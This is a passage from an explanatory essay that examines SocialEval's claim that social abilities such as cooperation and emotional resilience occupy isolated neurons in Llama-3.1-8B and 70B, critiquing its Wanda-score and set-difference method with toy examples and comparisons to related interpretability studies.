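# Do cooperation and emotional resilience occupy separate neurons in large language models?

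## What would it mean for two abilities to occupy separate neurons?

Large language models are neural networks that learn from text to predict what comes next. *SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reported that interpersonal abilities such as cooperation and emotional resilience activate isolated groups of neurons in two of these models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. The groups looked sparse in the smaller model (about 8 billion parameters) and more densely packed in the larger one (about 70 billion). The researchers liken this pattern to the functional regions of the human brain.

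SocialEval is mainly a benchmark that scores models on social intelligence using 153 branching stories in Chinese and English. Its neuron result takes up a few paragraphs and a set of pictures. If the result holds, someone could try to weaken or strengthen one social ability in a model without changing the others. Whether it holds depends largely on what "neuron" and "isolated" mean, and researchers use both words in more than one sense.

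### Inside a feed-forward block

Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Each list passes through 32 layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token by itself. Researchers mostly look for neurons in the feed-forward block.

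The block multiplies the list of 4,096 numbers separately by two matrices (grids of numbers called *weights*), producing two lists of 14,336 numbers. It applies a nonlinear function to one list and multiplies the result by the other, element by element. This gives one number for each of 14,336 *hidden units*, which is the unit's *activation* for that token. A third matrix, the down-projection, turns the activations back into 4,096 numbers, which the model adds to the list that entered the block.

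The last step is y = Wh, where h is the vector of activations and W is the down-projection matrix. Each hidden unit multiplies its outgoing weights by its activation and adds the results to the output. A unit with an activation of 2 and outgoing weights of 3 and −1 adds 6 to the first output number and subtracts 2 from the second. A unit with an activation of zero adds nothing, however large its weights are.

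Most researchers use "neuron" in a transformer to mean a hidden unit. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 of these over 32 layers. The 70B model has about 2.3 million, with 28,672 in each of 80 layers.

Chen and colleagues count differently. Their method produces a grid of importance scores with the same shape as the weight matrix, so each score belongs to a single weight, one link between one element going in and one coming out, even though they call the scores "per-neuron". On that count a single down-projection in the 8B model contains 4,096 × 14,336 "neurons", or nearly 59 million. (They describe the matrix only as belonging to the "MLP projection layer", MLP being another name for the feed-forward block. A Llama block has three matrices that could fit, and the down-projection is a natural reading. In all three, each weight attaches to exactly one hidden unit.)

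Whether "neuron" means a weight or a hidden unit matters because every hidden unit in the 8B model has 4,096 weights leading out of it. Some of those weights could clear the cut-off for one ability and miss it for the other, so two abilities could rely on exactly the same hidden units and still have different lists of weights. A reader who took "separate neurons" to mean "separate hidden units" would then be mistaken, even if every number in the study were correct.

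An importance score describes a network as it runs. To find out what a part of the network does, researchers usually interfere with it. *Ablation* means removing or replacing the activity of chosen units, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average, and measuring how performance changes. *Steering* means raising or lowering activations while the model runs and checking whether its output shifts in the expected direction.

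One hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, and study the features it finds rather than individual units. A *sparse autoencoder feature* is a direction in the model's activations, a particular mixture of many units, that is active on few inputs and often easier to interpret than any one unit.

### Cooperation and emotional resilience in people

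The names of the abilities come from the Behavioral, Emotional, and Social Skills Inventory (BESSI), a psychology questionnaire that Christopher Soto and colleagues introduced in 2022. It has 192 short items, six for each of 32 skills. Most of the skills belong to one of five domains: social engagement, cooperation, self-management, emotional resilience and innovation. Respondents rate how well they can do things like "Calm down when I'm feeling anxious".

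The wording is deliberate. Roberts, Soto and Napolitano, who helped write the inventory, also wrote *Toward an Integrative Model and Agenda for Social, Emotional, and Behavioral Skills*, which distinguishes skills (what a person can do when the situation calls for it) from personality traits (what the person tends to do). A shy student who can lead a group when necessary is low on the trait but high on the skill. The paper defines cooperation skills as capacities for maintaining positive social relationships, and emotional resilience skills as capacities for regulating emotions and moods.

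SocialEval adopts the five domains as its five interpersonal abilities. These are the ten skills it places under the two that matter here, with its definitions shortened:

| Cooperation | Emotional resilience |
|---|---|
| Teamwork: working with others towards shared goals | Stress regulation: managing stress, anxiety and fear |
| Trust: relying on others, and forgiving after a conflict | Optimism: keeping a positive outlook in adversity |
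| Perspective-taking: seeing the world from another's viewpoint | Anger management: responding calmly when provoked |
| Social warmth: making others feel welcome and valued | Confidence regulation: staying self-assured under criticism or failure |
| Ethical competence: keeping to moral standards in hard cases | Impulse regulation: holding back urges that lead to bad outcomes |

The skills overlap more across domains than the columns suggest. In *The Behavioral, Emotional, and Social Skills Inventory (BESSI)*, Lechner, Knopf and colleagues (2022) tested a German version of the inventory on 940 adults and used factor analysis, which groups skills by how people's ratings rise and fall together. Each skill gets a loading on each domain, roughly how strongly it belongs there once the other domains are accounted for. Ethical competence loaded .42 on cooperation and .38 on self-management, so it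 belongs almost equally to both. Trust belonged mainly to cooperation (.61) but also loaded .33 on emotional resilience. Perspective-taking had the highest cooperation loading of the five cooperation skills (.85) but loaded −.27 on emotional resilience. Impulse regulation fell between emotional resilience and self-management in the original American work, but leaned clearly towards emotional resilience in the German sample.

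Three further skills (adaptability, self-reflection and the capacity for independence) belonged to no domain in the original inventory. Chen and colleagues put all three under self-management, although the German data support that placement only for independence. This choice does not affect the comparison of cooperation with emotional resilience, but it shows that an "ability" here is a set of skills someone chose to group together, and a different grouping would give different neurons.

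*Examining SEB skills' incremental validity over personality traits in predicting academic achievement* (Yoon, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured teamwork, a cooperation skill, and stress regulation, an emotional resilience skill, in American high-school students. Among the roughly 480 students who filled in these scales, the two skills had a correlation of .36. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and this one means that differences on one scale account for about 13 percent of the differences on the other. Correcting for the scales' imperfect reliability raises the correlation to about .40.

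That is a fairly weak correlation for this questionnaire. In the same students, teamwork correlated .53 with the self-management skill, .51 with the social engagement skill and .43 with the innovation skill. Lechner and colleagues found that all 32 skills correlated positively with one another, at .49 on average after correcting for measurement error. Some of this correlation may come from the method, since Roberts and colleagues point out that when people rate themselves, their general sense of being good or bad at things tends to influence every answer. The .36 figure is also based on only one skill per domain, and using trust or warmth instead of teamwork might have given a different result.

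There is decent evidence that cooperation and emotional resilience are different abilities in people, related but far from interchangeable. The correlation between them doesn't show whether they share neurons, because it only measures whether people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Two skills can correlate because the same parents taught both, even if they share no brain mechanisms, and two uncorrelated skills can rely on the same mechanisms. A single trained copy of Llama also has no population across which to compute a correlation.

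### Resilience in a character's line

The borrowed name "emotional resilience" hides what SocialEval's ability test measures, which is whether a model can pick the line that shows resilience in a character. Chen and colleagues prompt the model to act as a named character and give it the character's public and private background and social goals, some information about the other characters, and the dialogue so far. They then ask about a particular skill and offer several candidate lines. One line shows the skill, and the rest are plausible distractors.

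A model therefore passes an anger-management item by picking the line in which the character keeps their temper, which requires no anger in the model. In people, recognising a calm reply is different from staying calm. Someone may coach a friend through exam panic very well and still panic before their own exam. The BESSI does not observe anyone staying calm either. *The Italian Behavioral, Emotional, and Social Skills Inventory (BESSI-I)*, by Feraco, Casali and colleagues, stresses that the inventory relies on people's own reports of their abilities and does not measure skill objectively. But respondents are at least reporting on their own emotions.

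Text can test part of cooperation better than it can test emotional resilience. Working out what another person believes and wants from what they have said is perspective-taking, even if the person is fictional. Trust is harder to test in text, because a model risks nothing when it picks a trusting line for a character.

The neuron analysis is even further removed from behaviour, because the model did not choose between answers. For this part of the study, Chen and colleagues joined each question to its correct answer and fed the pair to the model, leaving out items that involved more than one ability. They then recorded the model's internal activity at the end of the text, for example after a question about stress and a fitting reply. Since they wrote the questions to follow the psychological definitions of the skills, questions about stress and questions about teamwork presumably differ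 in vocabulary too.

SocialEval's items resemble psychologists' situational judgment tests, which present a scenario and grade the chosen response. According to Roberts and colleagues, such tests often correlate with each other and with intelligence even when they target different capacities, which makes it hard to isolate any one skill. A model might likewise use the same general reading comprehension to answer both cooperation and resilience items correctly.

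A cautious description of "emotional resilience neurons" might be "parts of the model that respond strongly to text about keeping one's composure". Such parts could be worth finding, but finding them would not show whether they help the model stay composed or portray a character who does.

### Four things "separable" can mean

Suppose the inputs are good enough and the abilities well defined. Someone who then calls cooperation and emotional resilience separable in a network could be making any of four claims:

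- Different units score highest for the two abilities.
- The high-scoring units for an ability sit together in the matrix.
- An observer could tell from the activations which ability an input concerns.
- Removing one group of units harms one ability and spares the other.

It is tempting to treat these as four degrees of the same thing, so that evidence for one is at least partial evidence for the next. They are logically independent, and a toy example is enough to show it. Take a layer with six hidden units in which every outgoing weight is 1. The layer's output is then the sum of its activations, and a unit's importance is just the size of its activation. Let the two highest-scoring units count as an ability's "neurons", and let an answer come out right whenever the sum reaches 8. Here are four such layers, each of which satisfies exactly one of the claims:

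| Layer | Units 1 to 6, cooperation | Units 1 to 6, resilience | The one claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.01, 0, 3, 3.01, 0, 3 | 3, 0, 3.01, 3, 0, 3.01 | Different units score highest |
| B | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | High-scoring units sit together |
| C | 5, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 | Activations reveal the ability |
| D | 5, 1, 0, 5, 0, 1 | 5, 1, 0, 5, 0, 1 | Removal harms one ability only |

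The numbers for layer A are averages, and on any single question an active unit can differ from its average by up to 1 in either direction. Units 1 and 4 rank highest for cooperation and units 3 and 6 for resilience, so the two lists have no units in common. But the rankings depend on a difference of only 0.01. Someone who saw the activations for one question could guess which ability it tested hardly better than chance, and deleting units 1 and 4 ruins nearly every answer to both kinds of question. Any procedure that ranks units and keeps the top few can turn a negligible difference into two lists that do not overlap. SocialEval produces its maps with a procedure of this kind, subtracting one ability's top-scoring units from the other's.

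In layer B, units 1 and 2 form a cluster that serves both abilities. The activations are identical, and removing either unit ruins both kinds of answer. A deeper problem is that a unit's position within a layer doesn't affect how the model works. One can shuffle the hidden units of a feed-forward block into any order, and the model will compute exactly the same thing as long as their weights move with them. Position matters in a brain because neighbouring cells can connect over short distances. The comparison with brain regions therefore relies most on the claim about position, which has less bearing on how the model works than the other three claims.

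In layer C, both abilities use units 1 and 4, and removing either unit brings both sums below 8. But an observer can easily tell the inputs apart by checking which of the two units is more active. Chen and colleagues have similar evidence from the final layer. They plotted its output for each input in two dimensions, and the five abilities formed more distinct clusters in the 70B model than in the 8B one. However, the model may not use a difference that an observer can detect. The difference could reflect only the topic of the question.

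Layer D adds the assumption that resilience answers are harder and require a sum of 11. Both abilities have the same activations and the same top scorers, units 1 and 4, which are not neighbours. Deleting the minor units 2 and 6 lowers the sum from 12 to 10, so cooperation answers still come out right but resilience answers fail. This is a causal effect, which Chen and colleagues did not test for, but it would be wrong to conclude that resilience is located in units 2 and 6. Resilience is just more fragile than cooperation, and any deletion in this layer that harms cooperation also harms resilience. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which deleting a second group of units has the reverse effect.

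## How are ability-specific neurons scored and isolated?

Rather than remove anything from the models, Chen and colleagues gave every weight a score for each ability and compared the top scorers. Their procedure combines methods that other researchers built for shrinking language models and for finding the weights behind a particular behaviour. It starts from the inputs described earlier, single-ability questions joined to their correct answers, and has six steps:

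1. Record the activations of the last token, just before the weight matrix under study.
2. Give every weight in the matrix a *Wanda score*, which is its absolute value times the size of the activation it receives.
3. Average these scores over all the questions for an ability.
4. Average again within blocks of 256 × 256 weights.
5. Keep the top scorers as the ability's "neuron region".
6. Delete from each ability's region whatever also appears in the other ability's region. This is a *set difference*.

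The published maps show only what remains after step 6.

The last token is a natural place to look. Attention in Llama passes information forwards, so only the last token can hold information from the whole text. That token is presumably often just a full stop or a closing quotation mark.

Chen and colleagues omit several details needed to repeat the analysis. They do not state the layer, the cut-off for a top score, or whether they used the Chinese or the English questions. SocialEval has 2,493 questions, spread unevenly over 32 skills, but they do not report how many were left for each ability after they removed the mixed ones. The paper links to an online repository with the label "Data".

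### A score built for pruning

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Wanda score in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* as a way to choose which weights to prune. *Pruning* means setting some of a network's weights to zero so that it needs less memory and computation.

A weight's effect on the output depends on both its size and the input it multiplies, so the obvious method of deleting the smallest weights can remove important ones. Suppose an output is the sum of two products: a weight of 1 times an input of 10, and a weight of 3 times an input of 1. Deleting the smaller weight lowers the output by 10, while deleting the larger one lowers it by only 3. Inputs this unequal are common in language models. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, in models with more than about 6 billion parameters, a few inputs are around 100 times larger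 than the rest.

The score follows from asking which deletions change a layer's output least. Take y = Wh again, with weights W and activations h. A mask M is a grid of zeros and ones in the same shape as W, with a zero for each weight to delete. For a given number of deletions, the best mask is the one that minimises

‖Wh − (M ⊙ W)h‖²

where ⊙ means multiplying element by element and ‖ ‖² means adding up the squares. (Chen and colleagues print this objective without fixing the number of deletions. As printed, the best mask would simply delete nothing.)

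There are far too many masks to try them all, so consider deleting a single weight, Wᵢⱼ, which links input j to output i. Output i changes by Wᵢⱼhⱼ, and the other outputs stay the same. Over many tokens, the squared changes add up to Wᵢⱼ² times the sum of the squares of hⱼ. The square root of this is the Wanda score:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖hⱼ‖

Here ‖hⱼ‖ is the *norm* of input j, the square root of its summed squares over all the tokens.

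The score exactly measures how much the layer's output changes when one weight is deleted. It is only approximate when several weights in the same row are deleted together, because their effects can cancel. If one weight adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, deleting both changes nothing, yet each has a score of 3. Sun and colleagues show that their score is a simplified version of the one in SparseGPT, an earlier and slower pruning method that accounts for how inputs vary together.

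The simplification is safer with a lot of text, because two unrelated inputs will have the same sign on some tokens and opposite signs on others, so their joint effects tend to average out. Sun and colleagues used 128 long passages. Chen and colleagues state the objective for a single token, where nothing can average out. However, they then average the scores over many questions, which probably makes up for much of this.

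Tests support the score for its original purpose, choosing which weights to delete. When Sun and colleagues used it to delete half the weights of LLaMA-7B, an older relative of the models in SocialEval, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0 to 54.2 percent. Deleting the smallest weights instead lowered it to 46.9 percent. With LLaMA-65B, using the score lowered accuracy only from 67.0 to 66.7 percent.

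Low-scoring weights evidently matter little. Chen and colleagues, however, use the highest-scoring weights. These contribute a lot to the layer's output on the texts used for scoring, but they may contribute just as much on every other text.

### One average per hidden unit

With only one token, the norm of input j is its absolute value, |hⱼ|. Chen and colleagues describe the quantity as the norm of the last token's whole hidden state, but they almost certainly didn't compute that. That norm is a single number, and multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged, so all five abilities would have the same top weights and every set difference would be empty. Their formula also takes a separate value for each input.

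Averaging over the questions for an ability then gives a simple result. If there are N questions, the average score of a weight is

(1/N) · (|Wᵢⱼ||hⱼ| for question 1 + … + |Wᵢⱼ||hⱼ| for question N) = |Wᵢⱼ| · aⱼ

where aⱼ is the mean of |hⱼ| over the questions. The weight comes out of the sum because it is the same for every question. It is also the same for every ability. All the difference between the cooperation map and the resilience map therefore comes from the activation averages aⱼ.

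If the matrix is the down-projection of the 8B model, each ability has nearly 59 million scores, but only 14,336 of the numbers used to calculate them vary with the ability, one for each hidden unit. If a unit is on average 10 percent more active for cooperation than for resilience, all 4,096 of its outgoing weights score exactly 10 percent higher for cooperation, and only those close to the cut-off are selected for one ability but not the other. A map of individual weights therefore contains no more information about how the abilities differ than a list of hidden units does.

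The averages also discard the sign of each activation. Activations in a Llama feed-forward block can be negative, and a unit at +2 pushes the output in the opposite direction from the same unit at −2. A unit that was always at +2 for cooperation and −2 for resilience would distinguish the two abilities perfectly, but its average would be 2 for both, and its weights would have identical scores for the two abilities.

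A smaller problem is that averaging absolute values gives rare, strong activations less weight than the L2 norm does. A unit with an activation of 4 on one question in four and zero on the others has the same average as a unit that is always at 1, but over four questions the first has a norm of 4 and the second a norm of 2. Sun and colleagues tried both measures and found that the norm tended to work better for pruning. If some units respond strongly to only a few kinds of social situation, the averages in SocialEval would understate those responses.

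### Averaging in blocks

Step 4 shrinks the grid of scores by averaging them in blocks of 256 × 256. In the 8B model's down-projection, this reduces a 4,096 × 14,336 grid to 16 × 56, or 896 blocks. Each block averages 65,536 scores for the weights that connect 256 hidden units to 256 outputs.

Chen and colleagues credit this step to Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*. Deng and colleagues select single hidden units by a different method, and the revised version of their paper describes no block averaging. They prompt a model to answer questions as a person with a given trait, such as extraversion, and then as a person with the opposite trait. For each unit, they measure how often its activation function gives a value above zero as the model writes in each role, and they keep the units whose two rates differ by more than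 10 percentage points.

Averaging over a block can hide a specialised unit. Suppose all 256 hidden units in a block have equal weights and an average activation of 1 for resilience. For cooperation, one of them doubles to 2 and the rest stay at 1. The block's average activation rises from 1 to 257/256, or about 0.4 percent, which is the same result as if every unit had risen by that amount and none were specialised. The order of hidden units is also arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the units in a block to have anything in common.

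Chen and colleagues describe the block averaging before the selection of top scorers. Taken literally, this means that they selected and subtracted whole blocks, so each "neuron" on a map stands for 65,536 weights. But they write of keeping the top "weights" after the averaging, so they may have selected individual weights and used the blocks only to draw the map. The two orders could produce quite different maps, and the description is too ambiguous to tell which one they used.

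### Subtracting one list from another

The set difference comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They score the same weights on two sets of texts, A and B. The weights specific to A are the top q percent for A minus the top p percent for B:

S(p, q) = S_A(q) − S_B(p)

The two cut-offs can differ. A larger p makes the test stricter, because a weight then counts as specific to A only if it ranks lower for B. Wei and colleagues also tested the weights they isolated by removing them from the model.

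Wei and colleagues rank weights within each row of the matrix, so every output has the same number of top weights. They took this method from Sun and colleagues, who found that in language models, though not in image classifiers, it worked better than ranking a whole layer together. Ranking the whole matrix together can give a few very active hidden units a large share of the top weights. Chen and colleagues do not say which ranking they used.

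A single row with four weights is enough to show how the subtraction works. Suppose the row has these values:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean activation, cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Mean activation, resilience | 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Score, cooperation | 4 | 3 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Score, resilience | 4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1 |

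If we keep the top two weights for each ability, cooperation has weights 1 and 2, and resilience has weights 1 and 3. Subtracting each list from the other leaves weight 2 as "cooperation-specific" and weight 3 as "resilience-specific".

The label on weight 3 is wrong, since its score and activation are both 2.8 for either ability. It appears on the resilience map only because the map always takes the two highest-scoring weights, and weight 2's score dropped from 3 to 2.7, below weight 3's.

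Weight 1 has the highest score for both abilities, and it vanishes from both maps. Someone looking at the maps would see one weight for each ability and no sign that the largest contributor is common to both. (The two maps can never share a weight, whatever the data, because the subtraction removes every shared one.)

The result also depends on the cut-off. If one keeps only the top weight, both lists contain weight 1, and if one keeps the top three, both contain weights 1, 2 and 3, so the differences are empty in both cases. Specific weights exist in this row only at a cut-off of two. A stricter p would have prevented the mistake, because subtracting the top three weights for either ability from the top two for the other leaves nothing.

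Comparing the activations themselves, roughly as Deng and colleagues do, would be more direct. With a minimum gap of 0.05 between the two averages, this comparison correctly shows that only the second input in the row differs, that it is more active for cooperation, and that no input is specific to resilience.

### The same method applied to mathematics

A set difference may still find something real. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used almost the same method to look for weights specific to mathematical reasoning. They compared school maths problems with either reading comprehension or general knowledge questions in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, including the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B.

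| | Chen and colleagues | Christ and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens behind each score | Last token only | All tokens of the input |
| Questions per ability | Not given | 500 in the main experiments |
| Matrices | One type in the feed-forward block | Attention and feed-forward, all layers |
| Cut-off | Not given | Eight values, from the top 0.01 to the top 15 percent |
| Block averaging | Yes | No |
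| Test by removal | No | Yes |

Christ and colleagues first removed the weights with the highest Wanda scores for maths, without any subtraction. This destroyed the models' performance on maths and on the other tasks, so these weights were mostly important for performance in general. The researchers then removed only the weights left after the subtraction. This also destroyed maths ability, but it harmed reading and general knowledge about as much as removing the same number of random weights. Performance also fell on three maths datasets that they had not used to select the weights, but mostly held up on five tasks outside maths.

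In the smallest Llama model, the subtraction cut the list from the top 15 percent of weights in each layer to between 1.5 and 1.8 percent of the model's parameters. So most of the top weights for maths were also top weights for the comparison task, even though solving sums and answering questions about a passage are very different tasks. Cooperation and resilience questions in SocialEval have the same format and come from the same stories, so they probably share at least as many top weights, and the subtraction would hide all of these.

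The removal tests are good evidence that some weights matter more for maths than for reading. However, Christ and colleagues report the cut-off that gave the best result for each model, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They also removed maths-specific weights but not reading-specific ones. The models had to write out their reasoning for the maths problems, whereas the main comparison tasks were multiple-choice, so maths may have suffered more partly because it was easier to disrupt. Removing reading-specific weights and finding maths intact would have ruled this out.

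Without a removal test to help them choose a cut-off, Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the top 1 percent or the top 10 percent better defined a neuron region.

### Scores that follow the effect to the output

The Wanda score measures only a weight's effect on its own layer's output. A weight can change that output a lot without affecting the model's answer if later layers don't use the change. Gradient-based scores try to estimate the effect on the answer. A *gradient* measures how much a small change in a weight would change the model's *loss*, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct text.

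Wei and colleagues use one such score, SNIP, next to the Wanda score. It is the absolute value of the weight times its gradient:

|Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

where L is the loss. This estimates how much the loss would change if one set the weight to zero, on the assumption that the loss changes in a straight line all the way. (Attribution patching applies the same approximation to activations.)

The two scores are closely related. Since y = Wh, the chain rule gives the gradient for a single token as gᵢhⱼ, where gᵢ is the effect on the loss of a small change in output i. The SNIP score is then

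|Wᵢⱼ| · |hⱼ| · |gᵢ|

which is the Wanda score times |gᵢ|. Suppose one weight adds 5 to an output that nothing later depends on, so that gᵢ is 0, and another adds 1 to an output with a gᵢ of 2. The Wanda scores are 5 and 1, and the SNIP scores are 0 and 2. The ranking reverses.

Gradient scores rely on a straight-line estimate, which can be far off when the deleted weight is large. They also take more computation and memory than Wanda, because computing gradients means running the calculation backwards through the model and storing many intermediate results. Wanda needs only an ordinary forward run, which makes it more practical for a 70B model.

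As a compromise, *Wanda++* (Yang, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) adds a gradient term to the activation norm before multiplying by the weight, but calculates the gradient within one layer at a time. It also adjusts the remaining weights slightly after each round of deletions. When it deleted two of every four weights, the full method reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by up to 32 percent compared with Wanda. The adjustment helped more than the new score did.

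*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses a score that departs further from Wanda. The researchers continued training copies of each model on Chinese, English or French text, and multiplied each weight's absolute value by the sum of its absolute gradients during that training. Each weight therefore has its own language-dependent factor, instead of sharing one with all the other weights of the same hidden unit. Such a score can detect that two languages use the same hidden unit through different connections, which the Wanda score in SocialEval cannot.

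A better estimate of a weight's importance does not by itself show that the weight is specific to one ability. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) combines weights with gradients to find small sets of critical parameters, at most 6,665 of the about 224 million in a final layer. Removing them made the models' writing collapse, while removing the same number of parameters chosen by weight or gradient alone left it fluent and correct. Most of the critical parameters were in the last layers, whatever the task.

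Llama predicts each token from the ones before it, so by the time it processes the last token of a correct answer, it has already predicted every token in that answer. Activations at the last token can only affect what comes next. SocialEval's maps are based on these activations, which may well reflect what a text is about but had no influence on the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A gradient score for that answer, calculated from the last token alone, would be zero for every weight in the matrix.

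## What did the comparison of an 8B and a 70B model find?

Chen and colleagues found that the 70B Llama model answers the ability questions more accurately than the 8B model, that its activations for the five abilities form clearer clusters, and that its weight maps look denser. They infer that language models gradually develop separate partitions for social abilities as they get bigger. The difference in accuracy is clear, but the clusters and maps are much harder to interpret, and neither shows that the larger model uses more separate neurons.

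### Accuracy on the ability questions

Screenwriters wrote SocialEval's 153 branching scripts, spending about 12 hours on each. At a typical branching point, the main character has two possible lines, which show different skills and take the story in different directions. The 2,493 ability questions are about these lines. Inspectors checked every script, with an average agreement of 95 percent, so the labels are probably decent.

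One question concerns A-Gan, an astronaut on a mission to save humanity. His spaceship breaks down, and the Captain asks which of them should go outside to fix it. The question is "How does A-Gan express his trust in the Captain?" In one option, A-Gan tells the Captain to go, because nobody on board handles a crisis better. In the others he promises to obey but suggests that the Captain do the repair anyway, panics about dying young, or proposes that they go out together. (The question names the skill it tests, so wording alone could set many trust questions apart from questions about stress.)

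The published examples all have four options, so guessing would give about 25 percent. Both models do far better than that, and worse than the average of 20 graduate students who answered a sample of the questions:

| Accuracy, percent | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, English | 57.61 | 73.56 | 84.57 |
| Emotional resilience, English | 59.15 | 69.48 | 79.06 |
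| Cooperation, Chinese | 62.63 | 77.53 | 82.65 |
| Emotional resilience, Chinese | 63.42 | 74.56 | 78.61 |

The 70B model outscores the 8B model by about 16 points on cooperation and 10 on emotional resilience in English, and by about 15 and 11 in Chinese. The larger advantage on cooperation could mean that the two abilities develop separately, but it could also mean that the resilience questions are harder, as the students found them to be, or more ambiguous.

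Models that are good at cooperation are nearly always good at emotional resilience. Across the 19 models in the main results table, the Chinese scores for the two abilities have a correlation of about 0.95 (calculated from the table). That is far higher than the 0.36 between teamwork and stress regulation in American students, but it doesn't prove that the abilities share neurons. Models with more parameters and better training data would tend to be better at both abilities, so the scores would rise together whether each model used the same units for both or a separate set for each.

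The exceptions don't settle the question either. In Chinese, Llama-3.1-8B scores about 4 points below Mistral's 8×22B model on cooperation and 5 points above it on emotional resilience. So the two scores don't always rise together, but these models come from different companies and were trained on different data, which might be enough to explain the difference.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) made the opposite inference from a low correlation, concluding that social intelligence is a distinct ability in language models. In *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, they gave 13 models a test of social judgement and compared the scores with those on academic benchmarks. The academic scores correlated more strongly with one another than with the social score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, slightly outscored GPT-4 on the social test (55.2 to 54.4 percent) but scored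 far lower on a test of general knowledge (67.4 to 81.3).

Their evidence is fairly weak even for that. The oldest model scored 0.4 percent on a four-option test, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so it presumably failed to give usable answers. One such score can distort a correlation across only 13 models. Neither a low correlation nor a high one is much evidence about neurons, since two abilities could use the same units and still benefit from different training data.

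### Clusters in the last layer

Chen and colleagues therefore looked inside the two models, recording the last layer's output at the last token for each question and correct answer. This output is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8B model and 8,192 in the 70B model. They then plotted the outputs using t-SNE, a method that places inputs with similar numbers near one another. The five abilities formed groups that overlapped noticeably in the 8B model and were more distinct in the 70B model.

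They judged this from the pictures and reported no measure of how well the groups separate. t-SNE is designed to preserve which points are neighbours and can distort larger distances, so the width of a gap in the picture is not a reliable guide to its width in the model. A better comparison would train a simple classifier to identify the ability from the full list of numbers and test it on new questions in both models.

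It is also unclear what the groups represent. The model uses the last layer's output at the last token to predict the next token, so inputs may end up together because similar words should follow them. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) reports a similar problem in a pilot experiment with multiple-choice questions, where the last-token states grouped more by the answer letter the model was about to give than by the subject of the question. SocialEval's inputs contain only the correct answer, so answer letters probably don't explain the groups here, but the last token may still be an odd place to look for an ability.

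Even if the 70B model does represent the five abilities more distinctly, it could use the same units for all of them. Armstrong and colleagues tested this possibility for academic subjects in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A simple classifier could identify a question's subject area, such as biomedicine or the humanities, from the activations with more than 85 percent accuracy. They then measured how each hidden unit divided its activity among four subject areas. None of the 939,008 units had more than 60 percent of its activity in a single area.

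They also set the activations of the 2 percent of units most selective for a subject to zero. Compared with removing random units, this lowered accuracy by a further 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and 3 to 8 points on the others. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as flat, which is a little strong, but much of the damage was clearly general. The lists of selective units for different subjects overlapped by at most 1.6 percent. So even when the lists are almost completely separate, removing the units on one of them can harm several abilities.

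A mixture of units can be specialised even when no single unit is. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tried to split a language model's activations into one part for grammar and another for meaning. First they only allowed themselves to sort the units into groups. Then they allowed rotations, which mix units together, and finally a wider range of linear mixtures. They scored each part by how much better it was than the other at finding sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning, with 1 as a perfect score:

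| Allowed transformation | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting units into groups | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Wider linear mixtures | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Saha and colleagues found most of the separation only when they could assign mixtures of units, rather than whole units, to each part. Their language models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they did not remove either part to see what the model would lose. They ran that test in small recurrent networks trained on simple decision tasks. In one type of network, assigning whole units to two tasks produced no double dissociation (a score of 0.00), while assigning mixtures of units produced a clear one (0.47).

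The clearer clusters in Llama-3.1-70B could therefore come from more distinct combinations of the same neurons. That would be an interesting finding about how the model represents social situations, but not evidence for separate neurons.

### Maps for ten pairs of abilities

Chen and colleagues' evidence about neurons comes from their weight maps, which they drew for all ten pairs of the five abilities. For every pair, they describe isolated regions that are sparse in the 8B model and denser in the 70B model.

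All ten pairs came out isolated, including cooperation and social engagement, which seem closer in people than cooperation and emotional resilience do. However, the subtraction guarantees this result. Splitting the cooperation questions into two random halves and mapping one half against the other would have been a useful check.

The five abilities form ten pairs, so each ability has four maps per model, one for each ability subtracted from it. A weight may appear on the cooperation map when emotional resilience is subtracted but not when innovation is. A weight specific to cooperation among all five abilities would appear on all four cooperation maps. Chen and colleagues do not report how many weights appear on all four.

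Another problem with comparing the two models is that the inputs always contain the correct answer, even when the model would have chosen a wrong one. Based on the English accuracy figures, the 8B model would have answered about two in five cooperation questions incorrectly, and the 70B model about one in four. A difference between the maps might therefore reflect how well each model understands the questions. Repeating the comparison with only the questions that both models answer correctly could test this.

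Chen and colleagues interpret the clusters and maps as "ability-specific functional partitions" like those of the human brain, and cite earlier work on "lobes" in language models as support.

### What the earlier work on lobes measured

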